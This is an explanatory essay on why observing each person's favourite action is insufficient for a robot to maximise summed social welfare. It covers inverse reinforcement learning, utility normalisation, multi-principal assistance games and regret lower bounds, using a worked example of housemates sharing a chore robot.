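# Why a person's best action is not enough to learn social welfare: demonstrations, rankings and utilities

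## What does it mean to learn social welfare from people's behaviour?

Social welfare is a measure of how good an outcome is for a group of people. A machine that serves a group needs some estimate of it. People rarely write down what every outcome is worth to them, so a natural alternative is to learn from what each person does when acting in their own interest. Learning social welfare this way draws on two fields. Social choice theory, which economists and philosophers have pursued for more than two hundred years, studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. A much younger line of work in computer science studies how to infer a person's preferences from their actions. What can be inferred from actions may not be enough to make decisions for the group.

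Suppose three housemates, Ruth, Omar and Ines, share a robot that can do one chore each evening: cook, clean or work in the garden. For a few weeks they take turns choosing, and each picks the chore they like best. After that, the robot must choose by itself for all three of them, using only a log of who picked what.

Each housemate has a *utility function*, which assigns each option a number for how much that person values it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to maximise a numerical score, call this a *reward function*. The option with the highest number is the person's favourite, or best action. When Ruth takes the controls and sets the robot to cook, she gives a *demonstration*, which is behaviour from which a machine can infer what she wants.

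*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the standard way of making that inference. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. IRL does the reverse, searching for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal, and noted that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

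Later versions of IRL allow for mistakes. In a common model, a person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × utility). *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes such a person as "noisily expert". The number β measures how closely the person's choices follow their utilities. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows, the probability of picking the favourite approaches 1. Someone with utilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three options would pick the first about 60% of the time at β = 2 and about 99% of the time at β = 10.

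### Adding utilities, and what a ranking leaves out

The usual definition of social welfare is the sum of everyone's utilities. With N people and M options, the welfare of option a is

W(a) = u₁(a) + u₂(a) + … + u_N(a),

where uᵢ(a) is the utility of option a to person i. Dividing by N gives the average, which puts the options in the same order. The table applies the definition to two imaginary versions of the household.

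| | A: cook | A: clean | A: garden | B: cook | B: clean | B: garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Omar | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Ines | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.60 |

The robot should cook in household A and clean in household B. Cleaning is better by a wide margin in B because Ines cares a great deal which chore the robot does, while Ruth and Omar hardly mind. Yet each person ranks the chores in the same order in both households, so a robot given only the three rankings, or only the three favourites, could not tell which household it was in.

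A ranking is *ordinal*, meaning that it gives the order of the options but not the size of the gaps between them. Utilities are *cardinal* when the size of the gaps is meaningful, so that we can say Ines prefers cleaning to cooking more strongly than Ruth prefers cooking to cleaning. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) treats IRL as one form of a general problem, which includes finding out whether someone prefers one event to another "and if so, by how much".

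Social choice theorists have mostly settled for rankings. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, say this is mainly because comparing two outcomes takes much less mental effort than attaching numbers to them. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, add that people's choices can often be read as ordinal information, so a system that records them may collect partial rankings without asking for any.

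Welfare can also be measured in ways other than summing utilities. The egalitarian measure judges an option by its value to the person who gets least from it, and the Nash measure multiplies utilities instead of adding them. Both favour cleaning in household A, where the sum favours cooking, though the two products are close (0.036 for cleaning and 0.035 for cooking). The argument about best actions concerns the sum. According to Boutilier and colleagues, using the sum assumes that people have cardinal utilities, that comparing them between people makes sense, and that the largest total is the right goal. They concede that these assumptions do not hold in every setting, but think they hold at least roughly in areas such as recommendation and electronic commerce.

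### Why utilities need a common scale

Suppose we double all of Ines's numbers in household A. She still picks cleaning, and she would still accept and refuse the same gambles. But cleaning now beats cooking in the household sum, by 1.7 to 1.4. If a person's choices are perfect, they fit any positive multiple of that person's utilities equally well, so the robot cannot learn from them which multiple to put into the sum. It needs a further assumption to fix the scale before it can meaningfully add one person's utilities to another's.

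The usual assumption is *unit-sum normalisation*, which means that each person's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1 across the options. Both households in the table satisfy it. Boutilier and colleagues explain it as giving everyone an equal pool of "utility points" to distribute. They point out that without it, a person with utility 1 for one option and 0 for the rest would have twice the influence of a person with utility 1/2 for a different option and 0 for the rest. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) makes explicit that the assumption is equivalent to letting people have any utilities and normalising each person's before summing, so nobody has to believe that real utilities come in this form.

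Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collected the reasons researchers give for normalising utilities. Normalised welfare does not depend on the units used for each person's utilities. Everyone gets something like one vote, and nobody can swamp the others by reporting enormous numbers. Aziz also lists a reason he calls "self-serving", which is that researchers want to prove guarantees about the welfare a rule achieves and have little hope of proving any reasonable ones if utilities have no bound.

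The unit-sum assumption can be wrong, though. A person who loves one chore and is indifferent to the others gives it the whole point, while a person who loves two chores just as much can give each only half a point. The normalised utilities also depend on where zero is set. Utilities of 10.1, 10 and 10 normalise to almost a third each, which describes someone who barely cares which chore they get. Subtracting 10 from each keeps the gaps the same but changes the normalised utilities to 1, 0 and 0. Unit-sum therefore makes sense only if zero has a definite meaning, such as getting no benefit.

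One alternative, *unit-range* normalisation, sets each person's best option to 1 and worst to 0. This removes the dependence on where zero is placed, but it gives a nearly indifferent person as wide a range of utilities as a passionate one. According to *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026), unit-sum remains the most widely used normalisation in this literature.

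Economists have long doubted that any such scale can come from preferences alone. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) recast the problem as finding a common unit. If an extra unit of some good always adds the same amount to everyone's utility, whatever else they have, that good can provide the unit. They extend the idea well beyond physical goods. They also show that one set of preferences may allow several such units, and that the choice of unit generally changes which outcomes have the higher total utility, so choosing one requires further economic or ethical considerations. Summing normalised utilities, which economists call relative utilitarianism, is one choice of unit among others.

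A reader who rejects all comparisons between people can still accept part of what follows. Aziz shows that if an option achieves, say, half of the highest possible normalised welfare, then no other option can at least double everyone's utility and more than double someone's. If one did, its normalised total would be more than twice as large and so exceed the maximum. This conclusion doesn't require comparing people, because rescaling Ruth's utilities doesn't change whether one option is twice as good for her as another.

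### Assistance games with one principal

IRL estimates a reward function but doesn't specify what a machine should do with it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that a robot that watches someone fetch coffee every morning should help that person get coffee, not pursue coffee for itself. They also object that IRL treats the person as acting alone, although people behave differently when they are teaching than when they just want to get the job done.

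Their alternative is the *assistance game*, which they call cooperative IRL. It has two players, a human (the *principal*) and a robot. At each step both act, and the state of the world changes with probabilities that depend on the two actions. Both receive the same reward, given by the human's reward function, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and revises it as it watches the human.

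One of their examples shows why the human might depart from the best action. The human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.53 to the human and a staple 0.47. If the human ignored the robot, the best action would be to make two paperclips. A robot that assumes the human is doing this learns only that paperclips are worth more than staples. If it started out treating all values as equally likely, it will make 90 paperclips, worth 47.7. The human could instead make one of each, giving up 0.06, to signal that the two are worth nearly the same. A robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. The example depends on the robot having options that the human lacks, whereas the housemates choose from the same three chores as their robot.

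Assistance games are hard to play well even though both players want the same thing. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied repeated play in which the human's preferences may change from round to round. They gave the first efficient learning algorithms proven to earn the players, per round in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

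### Several principals, and the argument of 2020

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) remarked in passing that it would be interesting to have the robot serve a group of people with competing objectives. Four years later, two of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, took this up with Arnaud Fickinger and Simon Zhuang in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which they presented at a workshop on incentives in machine learning. Andrew Critch joined them for a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), which they presented at a workshop on cooperative AI.

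A *multi-principal assistance game* has one robot and N people, each with a private reward function. The robot maximises a social welfare function of all N rewards, which in these papers is chiefly the sum. The papers give recommendation systems, autonomous vehicles and parole algorithms as examples of systems that already affect many people at once. With more than one principal, the robot can no longer match everyone's preferences, because they conflict. The game also stops being fully cooperative. Each person wants the best outcome for themselves while the robot seeks the best total, so a person may gain by acting as if they had different preferences. A recent survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), distinguishes models in which each party pursues its own utility until none can gain by changing only its own strategy from models that optimise one aggregate, such as social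 welfare. The 2020 papers have elements of both, since the robot optimises an aggregate while the people may play strategically.

Most of the two papers is about that strategic problem. They start from Allan Gibbard's theorems, by which, roughly, any collective decision procedure with more than two possible outcomes can be manipulated unless one person controls it. They then examine whether people will demonstrate honestly when the demonstration has consequences for them. The argument about information is a smaller part of the papers, and it would hold even if everyone were honest.

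Fickinger and colleagues define the general game on a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of a task with many steps. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities of moving from one state to the next given the action taken. A demonstration is then a whole path through the states, and a good action may bring its benefit only later. To study the question of information, they reduce the model to a single state, where an action has no effect on what is possible next. The result resembles a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem named after the slot machine, in which someone pulls one of M options, or "arms", in each round.

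In the textbook bandit, a single player does not know the arms' values and learns about them by trying the arms. Here, each arm has a fixed value to each person, each person knows their own values, and those values satisfy the unit-sum assumption. In the first paper's words, the people "are not exploring; they are communicating information to the robot". In each round, the robot either pulls an arm itself or hands control to one of the N people. When a person pulls an arm, the robot sees which arm they chose but not its value to them. The robot tries to minimise *regret*, the welfare lost over all rounds compared with always pulling the arm that is best for the group. Each round of handing over control adds to the regret, because people act in their own interest. The housemates and their robot are an example of this setting, with N = 3 and M = 3.

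Fickinger and colleagues claim that demonstrations in this setting "give only one mode of the reward function", that is, one peak of it, while the option with the highest total reward across people may be nobody's favourite. A robot that sees only best actions may therefore lack the information to find that option, however long it watches. To address this, Fickinger and colleagues propose rules for who acts when and which choices take effect. These rules give people reason to work down from their favourite option to their least preferred, which reveals their whole ranking.

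## How much does a person's best action reveal about their utilities?

Unit-sum normalisation lets us measure how little a person's best action reveals about their utilities. It restricts their possible utility functions to a bounded set, and an observation is more informative when it rules out more of that set.

### The triangle of possible utilities

With three options, the set is a triangle. Each corner represents a person who assigns all their utility to one option: (1, 0, 0) for someone who values only cooking, (0, 1, 0) for only cleaning and (0, 0, 1) for only gardening. The centre, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), represents someone who doesn't mind which chore the robot does. The nearer a point is to a corner, the larger that option's share of the person's utility. Fickinger and colleagues use the same triangle to measure how often a voter could gain by acting dishonestly.

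Two options have equal utility along each straight line from a corner through the centre to the opposite side. The three lines cut the triangle into six smaller triangles of equal area, one for each possible ranking. When Ruth sets the robot to cook, the robot learns that her utilities lie in one of the two small triangles that touch the cooking corner, a third of the whole. Her full ranking would narrow this to one small triangle, a sixth of the whole. By the same symmetry, with M options, knowing the favourite leaves 1/M of the set and knowing the full ranking leaves 1/M!, where M! stands for M × (M − 1) × … × 1.

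The remaining region is small in area but long. For the ranking cook, clean, garden, its corners are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). It contains both Ruth's utilities in household A (0.70, 0.20 and 0.10) and her utilities in household B (0.40, 0.35 and 0.25). A robot that treated every point in the region as equally likely would estimate her utilities as the average, about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, in either household. That estimate is fairly close in household A, but in household B it makes the gap between cooking and cleaning more than six times too large.

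### Counting in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning which of M equally likely options is someone's favourite gives log₂(M) bits, and learning their ranking gives log₂(M!) bits if all rankings are equally likely. These are upper limits, because a robot learns less from an answer it already had reason to expect.

For three chores, the favourite gives at most 1.6 bits of information and the full ranking at most 2.6. For ten options, the limits are 3.3 and 21.8 bits. The 21.8 bits are the sum of a first choice from ten options (3.3 bits), a second choice from the remaining nine (3.2 bits), and so on down to a choice between the last two (1 bit). Most of the information in the ten-option ranking therefore comes from the choices after the first, and their share grows with the number of options. With a hundred options,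 the favourite gives at most 6.6 bits and the ranking at most about 525.

Even a ranking leaves out a lot. Suppose the robot has to learn all ten utilities to the nearest hundredth. There are about 4.3 trillion ways to divide a hundred hundredths among ten options, so identifying the right division takes about 42 bits. The favourite supplies at most 8% of that, and the ranking about half. Learning the utilities to the nearest thousandth takes about 71 bits, but the ranking still supplies at most 21.8.

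### The bounds that remain

A person's favourite action and their ranking of the actions both limit what their utilities can be. The proofs assume only that no utility is negative and that the utilities add up to 1.

The favourite is worth at least 1/M. If it were worth less, every other option would be too, and the M utilities would add up to less than 1. Any other option is worth at most 1/2, because the favourite is worth at least as much and the two together cannot exceed 1. More generally, the option in k-th place is worth at most 1/k, because each of the k − 1 options above it is worth at least as much and the k options together cannot exceed 1.

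These bounds are the tightest possible without further information. A person who gives 1/k to each of their top k options and 0 to the rest reaches the bound for k-th place, and a person who gives every option 1/M reaches the bound for the favourite. The table shows the possible utilities with ten options.

| Place in the person's ranking | Robot knows only the favourite | Robot knows the full ranking |
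|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.10 to 1 | 0.10 to 1 |
| 2nd | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 3rd | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.33 |
| 5th | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.20 |
| 10th | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.10 |

The ranking rules out all but one part in 3.6 million of the set, but it does not narrow the range for the favourite. It identifies the runner-up but leaves that option's range at 0 to 0.50. It is more useful for lower-ranked options, because it shows that they cannot be worth much to this person.

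The bounds also depend heavily on the normalisation. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, points out that the best action depends only on the order of the utilities, so any increasing transformation of a utility function explains the same choices. If we square Ruth's utilities in household A and rescale them to add up to 1, we get about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, which fit all her choices just as well. Krishnamurthy concludes that a single estimate of the utility function is not useful here, and recommends keeping the whole set of functions that fit.

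### Why watching longer does not help

If Ruth chooses perfectly and has no ties, the probability that she picks cooking is 1 under every utility function that has cooking as the favourite, and 0 under every other. Her first choice eliminates the functions that give it probability 0, which leaves the robot with a third of the triangle. The remaining functions all give her later choices probability 1, so even a thousand evenings of choices would not help the robot distinguish between them.

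*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states the general principle that if two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, no amount of demonstration can distinguish them. More data helps only if the two functions predict different data. They do when choices are noisy, because the frequency of mistakes then depends on the gaps between utilities. They also do when a person has two equally good favourites and alternates between them, which places that person on one of the dividing lines in the triangle.

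### Tasks with many steps

In a task with many steps, a person acts in many situations with different options. Suppose the robot can cook only when there is food. Ruth has it cook when there is food and clean when there isn't. Together, these two choices show her full ranking.

A choice that involves delay can reveal more than a ranking. Suppose Ruth can have the robot clean tonight and stand idle for the next two evenings, or stand idle for two evenings and cook on the third. An idle evening is worth 0 to her, and each evening of delay multiplies a benefit by a *discount factor*, γ, of 0.9. She will wait if 0.81 times her utility for cooking exceeds her utility for cleaning. In household A she waits, because 0.57 is more than 0.20. In household B she has the robot clean at once, because 0.32 is less than 0.35. The choice separates two versions of Ruth who have the same ranking, but it doesn't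 determine her exact utilities. Waiting leaves 83% of the small triangle for her ranking, and cleaning at once leaves 17%.

Ng and Russell worked out the general condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They considered a *policy*, a rule that specifies an action for every state, and assumed that rewards depend only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, P* the matrix of probabilities of moving between states when the person follows the policy, and Pₐ the matrix for some other action a. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every a and in every state,

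(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP*)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward that a person starting there can expect from following the policy. So the policy's action must lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as the one any other action would lead to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition by noting that the reward for the current state is the same whatever the person does there, so it cancels out of the comparison.

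With S states and M actions, the policy supplies S × (M − 1) inequalities, compared with M − 1 for a single choice, and can carry up to S × log₂(M) bits. But the number of unknowns also grows, to S rewards if they depend only on the state and S × M if they also depend on the action.

### What a whole policy leaves open

Giving every state the same reward, such as 0, always satisfies Ng and Russell's condition, because every policy is then optimal. Normalising rules out the all-zero reward but not indifference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires the rewards for all pairs of state and action to be non-negative and add up to 1, which extends the triangle to sequential tasks. A reward that gives every pair an equal share still fits any behaviour. It corresponds to the centre of the triangle, where all six small triangles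 meet. Ruth's decision to wait ruled out indifference only because the robot knew that idle evenings were worth nothing to her. If they might be worth as much as any chore, Ruth could have waited even if she did not care what the robot did.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe the opposite extreme in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. If the person has one optimal action in each state, their behaviour is also explained by a reward that is positive for that action and 0 for every other action. For a single choice among three options, this reward is the corner of the triangle. The same optimal behaviour could therefore come from someone who is indifferent between all the actions or from someone who cares only about the ones they chose.

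Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the underlying problem informally: there can be several different reasons for doing the same thing. The earlier paper by Skalse and colleagues describes exactly which changes to a reward function leave the optimal actions the same in every state. A new reward R′ has this property if there is some number Ψ(s) for each state s such that

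E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when action a was optimal in state s under the old reward. Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over the next states that may follow. To build such a reward, choose any value Ψ for each state. Then set the rewards so that each optimal action achieves that value exactly and every other action falls short of it, by any amount. With one optimal action per state, that gives S values and S × (M − 1) shortfalls to choose freely, which is as many free numbers as there are average rewards for the S × M pairs of state and action. The policy restricts their ranges without fixing any of them. If there is only one state, the result reduces to the bandit case, in which the favourite has the highest number and the others can have anything lower.

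One family of these changes, *potential shaping*, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ assigns any number to each state. In effect, it adds a bonus when the person enters a state and subtracts it when they leave. Over a whole path the bonuses cancel, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, so the same behaviour stays optimal. This makes it hard to separate immediate rewards from later ones. For example, the robot cannot tell whether Ruth values having food in the house for its own sake or for the cooking that follows. This ambiguity would not matter when adding up several people's utilities, because it changes the total for every policy by the same amount. The unknown shortfalls do matter, because they determine how much a person loses when the robot does something other than that person's best action.

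A robot usually sees only part of a person's policy. A person who acts optimally may never enter some states, and their behaviour then puts almost no constraint on the reward there. Skalse and colleagues show that the main restriction is that the reward can't be high enough to make going there better than what the person did. If Ruth never lets the fridge run empty, the robot never finds out whether she prefers cleaning to gardening.

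If a person chose noisily, and the robot knew how noisily, their choices would reveal how far each action falls short of the best one. Cao and colleagues show that, in a standard model of noisy choice, one number per state remains undetermined even after unlimited observation. Observing the same person in a sufficiently different environment can determine those numbers up to a constant.

Even if an observer knows the rewards, a person's best action may not fully reveal their utilities. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) assume that the observer knows the reward function and wants to learn the person's attitude to risk, which they represent as a curve that converts total reward into how much the person values it. In their example, a person chooses once between two actions, and a range of possible curves would make that choice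 optimal. They also prove that curves that fit the person's behaviour in one environment can give wrong predictions in another.

Many IRL algorithms still return a single reward function, so they need an extra rule for choosing it. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. For a single choice under unit-sum normalisation, the largest possible gap between the favourite and the runner-up is 1, so this rule assigns 1 to each person's favourite and 0 to everything else. A robot that added up these estimates would just be counting how many housemates favour each option. In both households it would get 2 for cooking and 1 for cleaning, so it would cook even in household B, where cleaning is worth twice as much to the group as cooking.

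## Why is the best action enough to help one person but not several?

If Ruth lived alone, the robot could give her her favourite every evening by repeating what she had done. It would not matter that her best action leaves most of her utility function unknown. The unknown part matters once a second person moves in, because the robot may then have to do something that one or both of them would not have chosen.

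### One person

Fickinger and colleagues compare the two cases in two theorems about regret over T rounds. Both theorems assume that people choose perfectly (infinite β) and that the robot uses an *explore-then-commit* strategy, which explores up to some stopping time and then exploits (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016, *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*). Here the robot explores by handing over control and watching, then commits to one option for all the remaining rounds.

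By Theorem 5, the regret with one person is zero, whatever that person's utilities are. This is because social welfare is then just that person's utility. Ruth picks the option with the highest utility whenever she has control, so exploring loses nothing. After watching her for one evening, the robot can commit to the option she picked, which loses nothing either. If she has two equally good favourites, it doesn't matter which one the robot saw.

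Exploring usually loses more reward than it does here. In an ordinary bandit, it means pulling bad arms, and Garivier and colleagues prove that explore-then-commit strategies are necessarily suboptimal even with two arms.

Skalse and Abate make a similar point about tasks with many steps. Optimal behaviour is enough to construct an optimal policy for the same environment, but it does not generally determine how the other policies rank. It always does so only when there is a single state and two actions. A robot working for Ruth alone does not need that ranking as long as it has the same options she had. If the oven breaks, it has to choose between cleaning and gardening, and her evenings of cooking do not show which she prefers. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in how actions affect the environment, even in one state, removes the guarantee that an inferred reward function leads to the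 right policy.

Ruth doesn't have to choose perfectly for copying to work. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied a robot that sees which arm a person suggests in each round and then decides for itself which arm to pull. They assumed that the person suggests the best arm more often than any other, and had the robot pull whichever arm the person had suggested most often so far. Its total expected regret is at most

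Σ (u* − uₐ) / (√f* − √fₐ)²,

where the sum runs over all the arms except the best one, u* and f* are the best arm's utility and the probability that the person suggests it, and uₐ and fₐ are the same quantities for arm a. The number of rounds does not appear, because the probability that a wrong arm is still in the lead falls exponentially with time. In a standard bandit, by contrast, regret has to grow at least in proportion to log T.

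For Ruth's utilities in household A and β = 2, the bound is about 10.3. If she kept control, she would lose about 0.22 per evening through her mistakes, so within seven weeks she would have lost more than the robot is expected to lose in total.

Copying can fail if the person is still finding out what they like. Suppose Ruth knows how much she enjoys having the robot cook. She tries gardening once, gets an unlucky result and goes back to choosing cooking. The robot sees her choose mostly cooking, so it cooks, and neither of them discovers that gardening is usually better. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot that copies the most frequent suggestion can get stuck in this way when the person always picks what has seemed best so far. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, they also tested robots that wrongly assumed the person already knew how good each option was. These robots did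 worse than no help for four of the five learning strategies tested.

Zero regret also depends on Ruth's preferences staying the same. In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, preferences can change every round, and the algorithms can fall short even of the 63% benchmark. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly like T^(3/4), or like √T if the two players agree on a code beforehand. Apart from logarithmic factors, √T is the best possible rate. Both totals grow more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

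### Two people and a compromise

With several people, the loss per round may never shrink. By Theorem 6, there is a utility profile (a utility function for each person) for which an explore-then-commit robot's regret grows at least in proportion to T.

The second paper by Fickinger and colleagues has an example in a footnote, with two people and three options. Suppose that Omar has moved out, and that Ruth and Ines have these utilities:

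| | Cook | Clean | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ines | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Ruth always has the robot cook, and Ines always has it garden. Neither would ever choose cleaning, though it is the best chore for the two of them together.

The first paper measures regret in average welfare, which is 0.4 for cleaning and 0.3 for each of the other chores. A robot that commits to cooking or gardening loses 0.1 every evening, a quarter of what it could have achieved. A robot that alternates, cooking for Ruth one evening and gardening for Ines the next, treats them equally but still loses 0.1 each time.

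The example alone doesn't prove Theorem 6, because a robot that ignored Ruth and Ines and always cleaned would have no regret in this household. To show that the robot lacks the information it needs, we have to find another household in which Ruth and Ines behave exactly the same way but cleaning is a mistake.

### Why no strategy avoids the loss

In an all-or-nothing household, Ruth's utilities are 1 for cooking and 0 for the rest, and Ines's are 1 for gardening and 0 for the rest. Average welfare is then 0.5 for cooking, 0.5 for gardening and 0 for cleaning. Ruth picks cooking and Ines picks gardening, as they do in the earlier household, called the compromise household here. The table gives the average welfare the robot loses per round.

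| The robot's choice | Compromise household | All-or-nothing household |
|---|---|---|
| Cook or garden | 0.1 | 0 |
| Clean | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clean with probability 1/6, otherwise cook or garden | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The last row is the best that a robot can guarantee without knowing which household it is in. The robot's observations are the same in both households. In both, it sees cooking when Ruth has control and gardening when Ines does, and it never sees the value of a chore that it does itself. If its history is the same in both households up to some round, its next decision is the same too (or has the same probabilities, if it randomises), and so is what it sees next. The two histories therefore stay the same in every round.

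Let m be the share of the T rounds in which the robot is expected to clean, which must be the same in both households. In all the other rounds someone cooks or gardens, whether that is the robot's own decision or that of Ruth or Ines. The regret is therefore

- 0.1 × (1 − m) × T in the compromise household, and
- 0.5 × m × T in the all-or-nothing household.

Five times the first regret plus the second equals 0.5 × T, whatever m is. If both regrets were below T/12, this sum would be less than 6 × T/12 = 0.5 × T. So at least one regret is T/12 or more, or about 0.083 per round. If the robot cleans a sixth of the time, both regrets are exactly T/12.

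The proof does not require the robot to explore first and commit later, so it also covers a robot that keeps returning control to the housemates or changes its choice every week. By Theorem 6, for every robot there is a household in which it does badly. That household depends on the robot, because in any given household some robot will happen to guess right.

A robot might start with a belief about which household is more likely. That would help it choose, but watching would not improve the belief, because both households make the observed choices equally likely. Since cleaning by mistake is five times as bad as failing to clean when it should, the robot should clean only if it initially gave the compromise household a probability above 5/6. Full rankings would not be enough to decide whether to clean either, because Ruth and Ines could rank the chores as they do in the compromise household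 and still value cleaning at only 0.02 each.

The loss can occur even without a compromise option. Suppose there are only two chores, cooking and cleaning, and that Ruth prefers cooking and Ines prefers cleaning. If Ruth's utilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and Ines's are 0.4 and 0.6, cooking wins by an average of 0.65 to 0.35. If Ruth's are 0.6 and 0.4 and Ines's are 0.1 and 0.9, cleaning wins by the same margin. The robot sees the same choices in both cases, and tossing a coin loses 0.15 per round in each, which is more than in the three-chore example. The best option for the group is now somebody's favourite, but the robot can't tell whose. By Skalse and Abate's result, a single state with two actions is the only setting in which optimal behaviour always reveals a person's complete order of policies, but here even both people's complete orders don't determine which chore is better for the group.

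### The wrong information, and plenty of it

Chan and colleagues derive how much a robot must learn to help one person. Suppose each of the M arms is equally likely to be the best. For the robot to pull a wrong arm with probability at most f, the person's actions must carry at least (1 − f) × log₂(M) − 1 bits of information about which arm is best. If the person always chooses the best arm, observing one choice provides log₂(M) bits, which is enough to identify that arm.

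Ruth's and Ines's favourite chores aren't enough to identify the best chore for the household, even though, by the same count, they can carry more than enough bits. Identifying the best of three chores takes at most 1.6 bits, and their two favourites can carry up to 3.2. But once the robot knows that Ruth likes cooking best and Ines likes gardening best, it still has to find out what each of them would lose if it cleaned, and their choices carry no information about which of the two households they live in.

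Partial monitoring is a general model of repeated decisions in which the decision-maker need not see the reward of its own actions. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) sorts a broad class of these problems, called games, into four categories: trivial, easy, hard and hopeless. In the worst case, regret over T rounds is zero in trivial games, grows roughly like √T in easy games and T^(2/3) in hard games, and grows in proportion to T in hopeless games. A robot helping one person who always chooses their best action is playing a trivial game, because handing over control is optimal whatever that person's utilities are. Adding a second person with a different favourite action can make the game hopeless.

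One of Kirschner and colleagues' examples shows that restricting which cases are possible can make up for observations that reveal nothing. In it, the learner gets the same signal whatever it does, so it can never learn anything. If the first of its two actions is best in every case that the rules allow, the learner needs no information and has zero regret when it chooses that action. If the rules also allow a case in which the second action is best, any learner has linear regret in at least one of the two cases. For the housemates, the restriction would be an assumption about how their utilities are related.

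### When people are like-minded

The simplest such assumption is that everyone has the same favourite. That option is then best for the group too, and copying it has zero regret, just as with one person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) makes a weaker assumption. In its model, each action in each state has a list of d features, and a person's reward for the action is a weighted sum of them. Each person's weights are a shared underlying set plus random noise, drawn independently from the same distribution for everyone.

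They justify this with the philosopher John Rawls's analogy that people share a set of moral rules much as speakers share a grammar, but make mistakes in applying them. The machine aims to do well according to the underlying reward function. If the noise in people's reward functions averages out to zero, the underlying function is close to the average of a large group's reward functions, so the machine's goal agrees with maximising average welfare.

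Their main guarantee concerns IRL algorithms that *match features*, such as Apprenticeship Learning and Max Entropy. These algorithms look for a policy whose expected feature totals, discounted over time, are close to the average totals in everyone's demonstrations. Because rewards are weighted sums of features, two policies with the same totals earn the same reward. The resulting policy therefore does almost exactly as well as the *uniform mixture*, which picks one of the people at random and follows that person's optimal policy throughout.

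With three features and a discount factor of 0.9, the guarantee requires about 80,000 demonstrators to be 95% sure of coming within 1 of the mixture's reward, when no policy can earn more than about 17. Noothigattu and colleagues think such numbers are realistic for some applications, and mention an earlier system that learned to decide ethical dilemmas from 1.3 million people.

If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the uniform mixture's expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to d × σ. Adding demonstrators doesn't close this gap, because some will always have bad policies. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in the worst case no algorithm can close it, after trying hard to prove the opposite. They construct a single-state problem with three actions, each the favourite of exactly a third of the population. Two reward functions with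 different best actions both produce this split. The proof has the same form as the one with two households, except that here even an infinite number of people would not help.

An algorithm can do better in less contrived cases with a single state, a setting Noothigattu and colleagues call the *inverse multi-armed bandit*. If it knows the noise distribution, it can calculate what share of people should have each arm as their favourite under any candidate set of underlying weights. It then searches for the weights whose predicted shares best fit the observed ones. If the arms' features are sufficiently varied, this search is a convex problem, so it has no false optima to get stuck in. Similar searches can check whether any other best arm would fit the data equally well.

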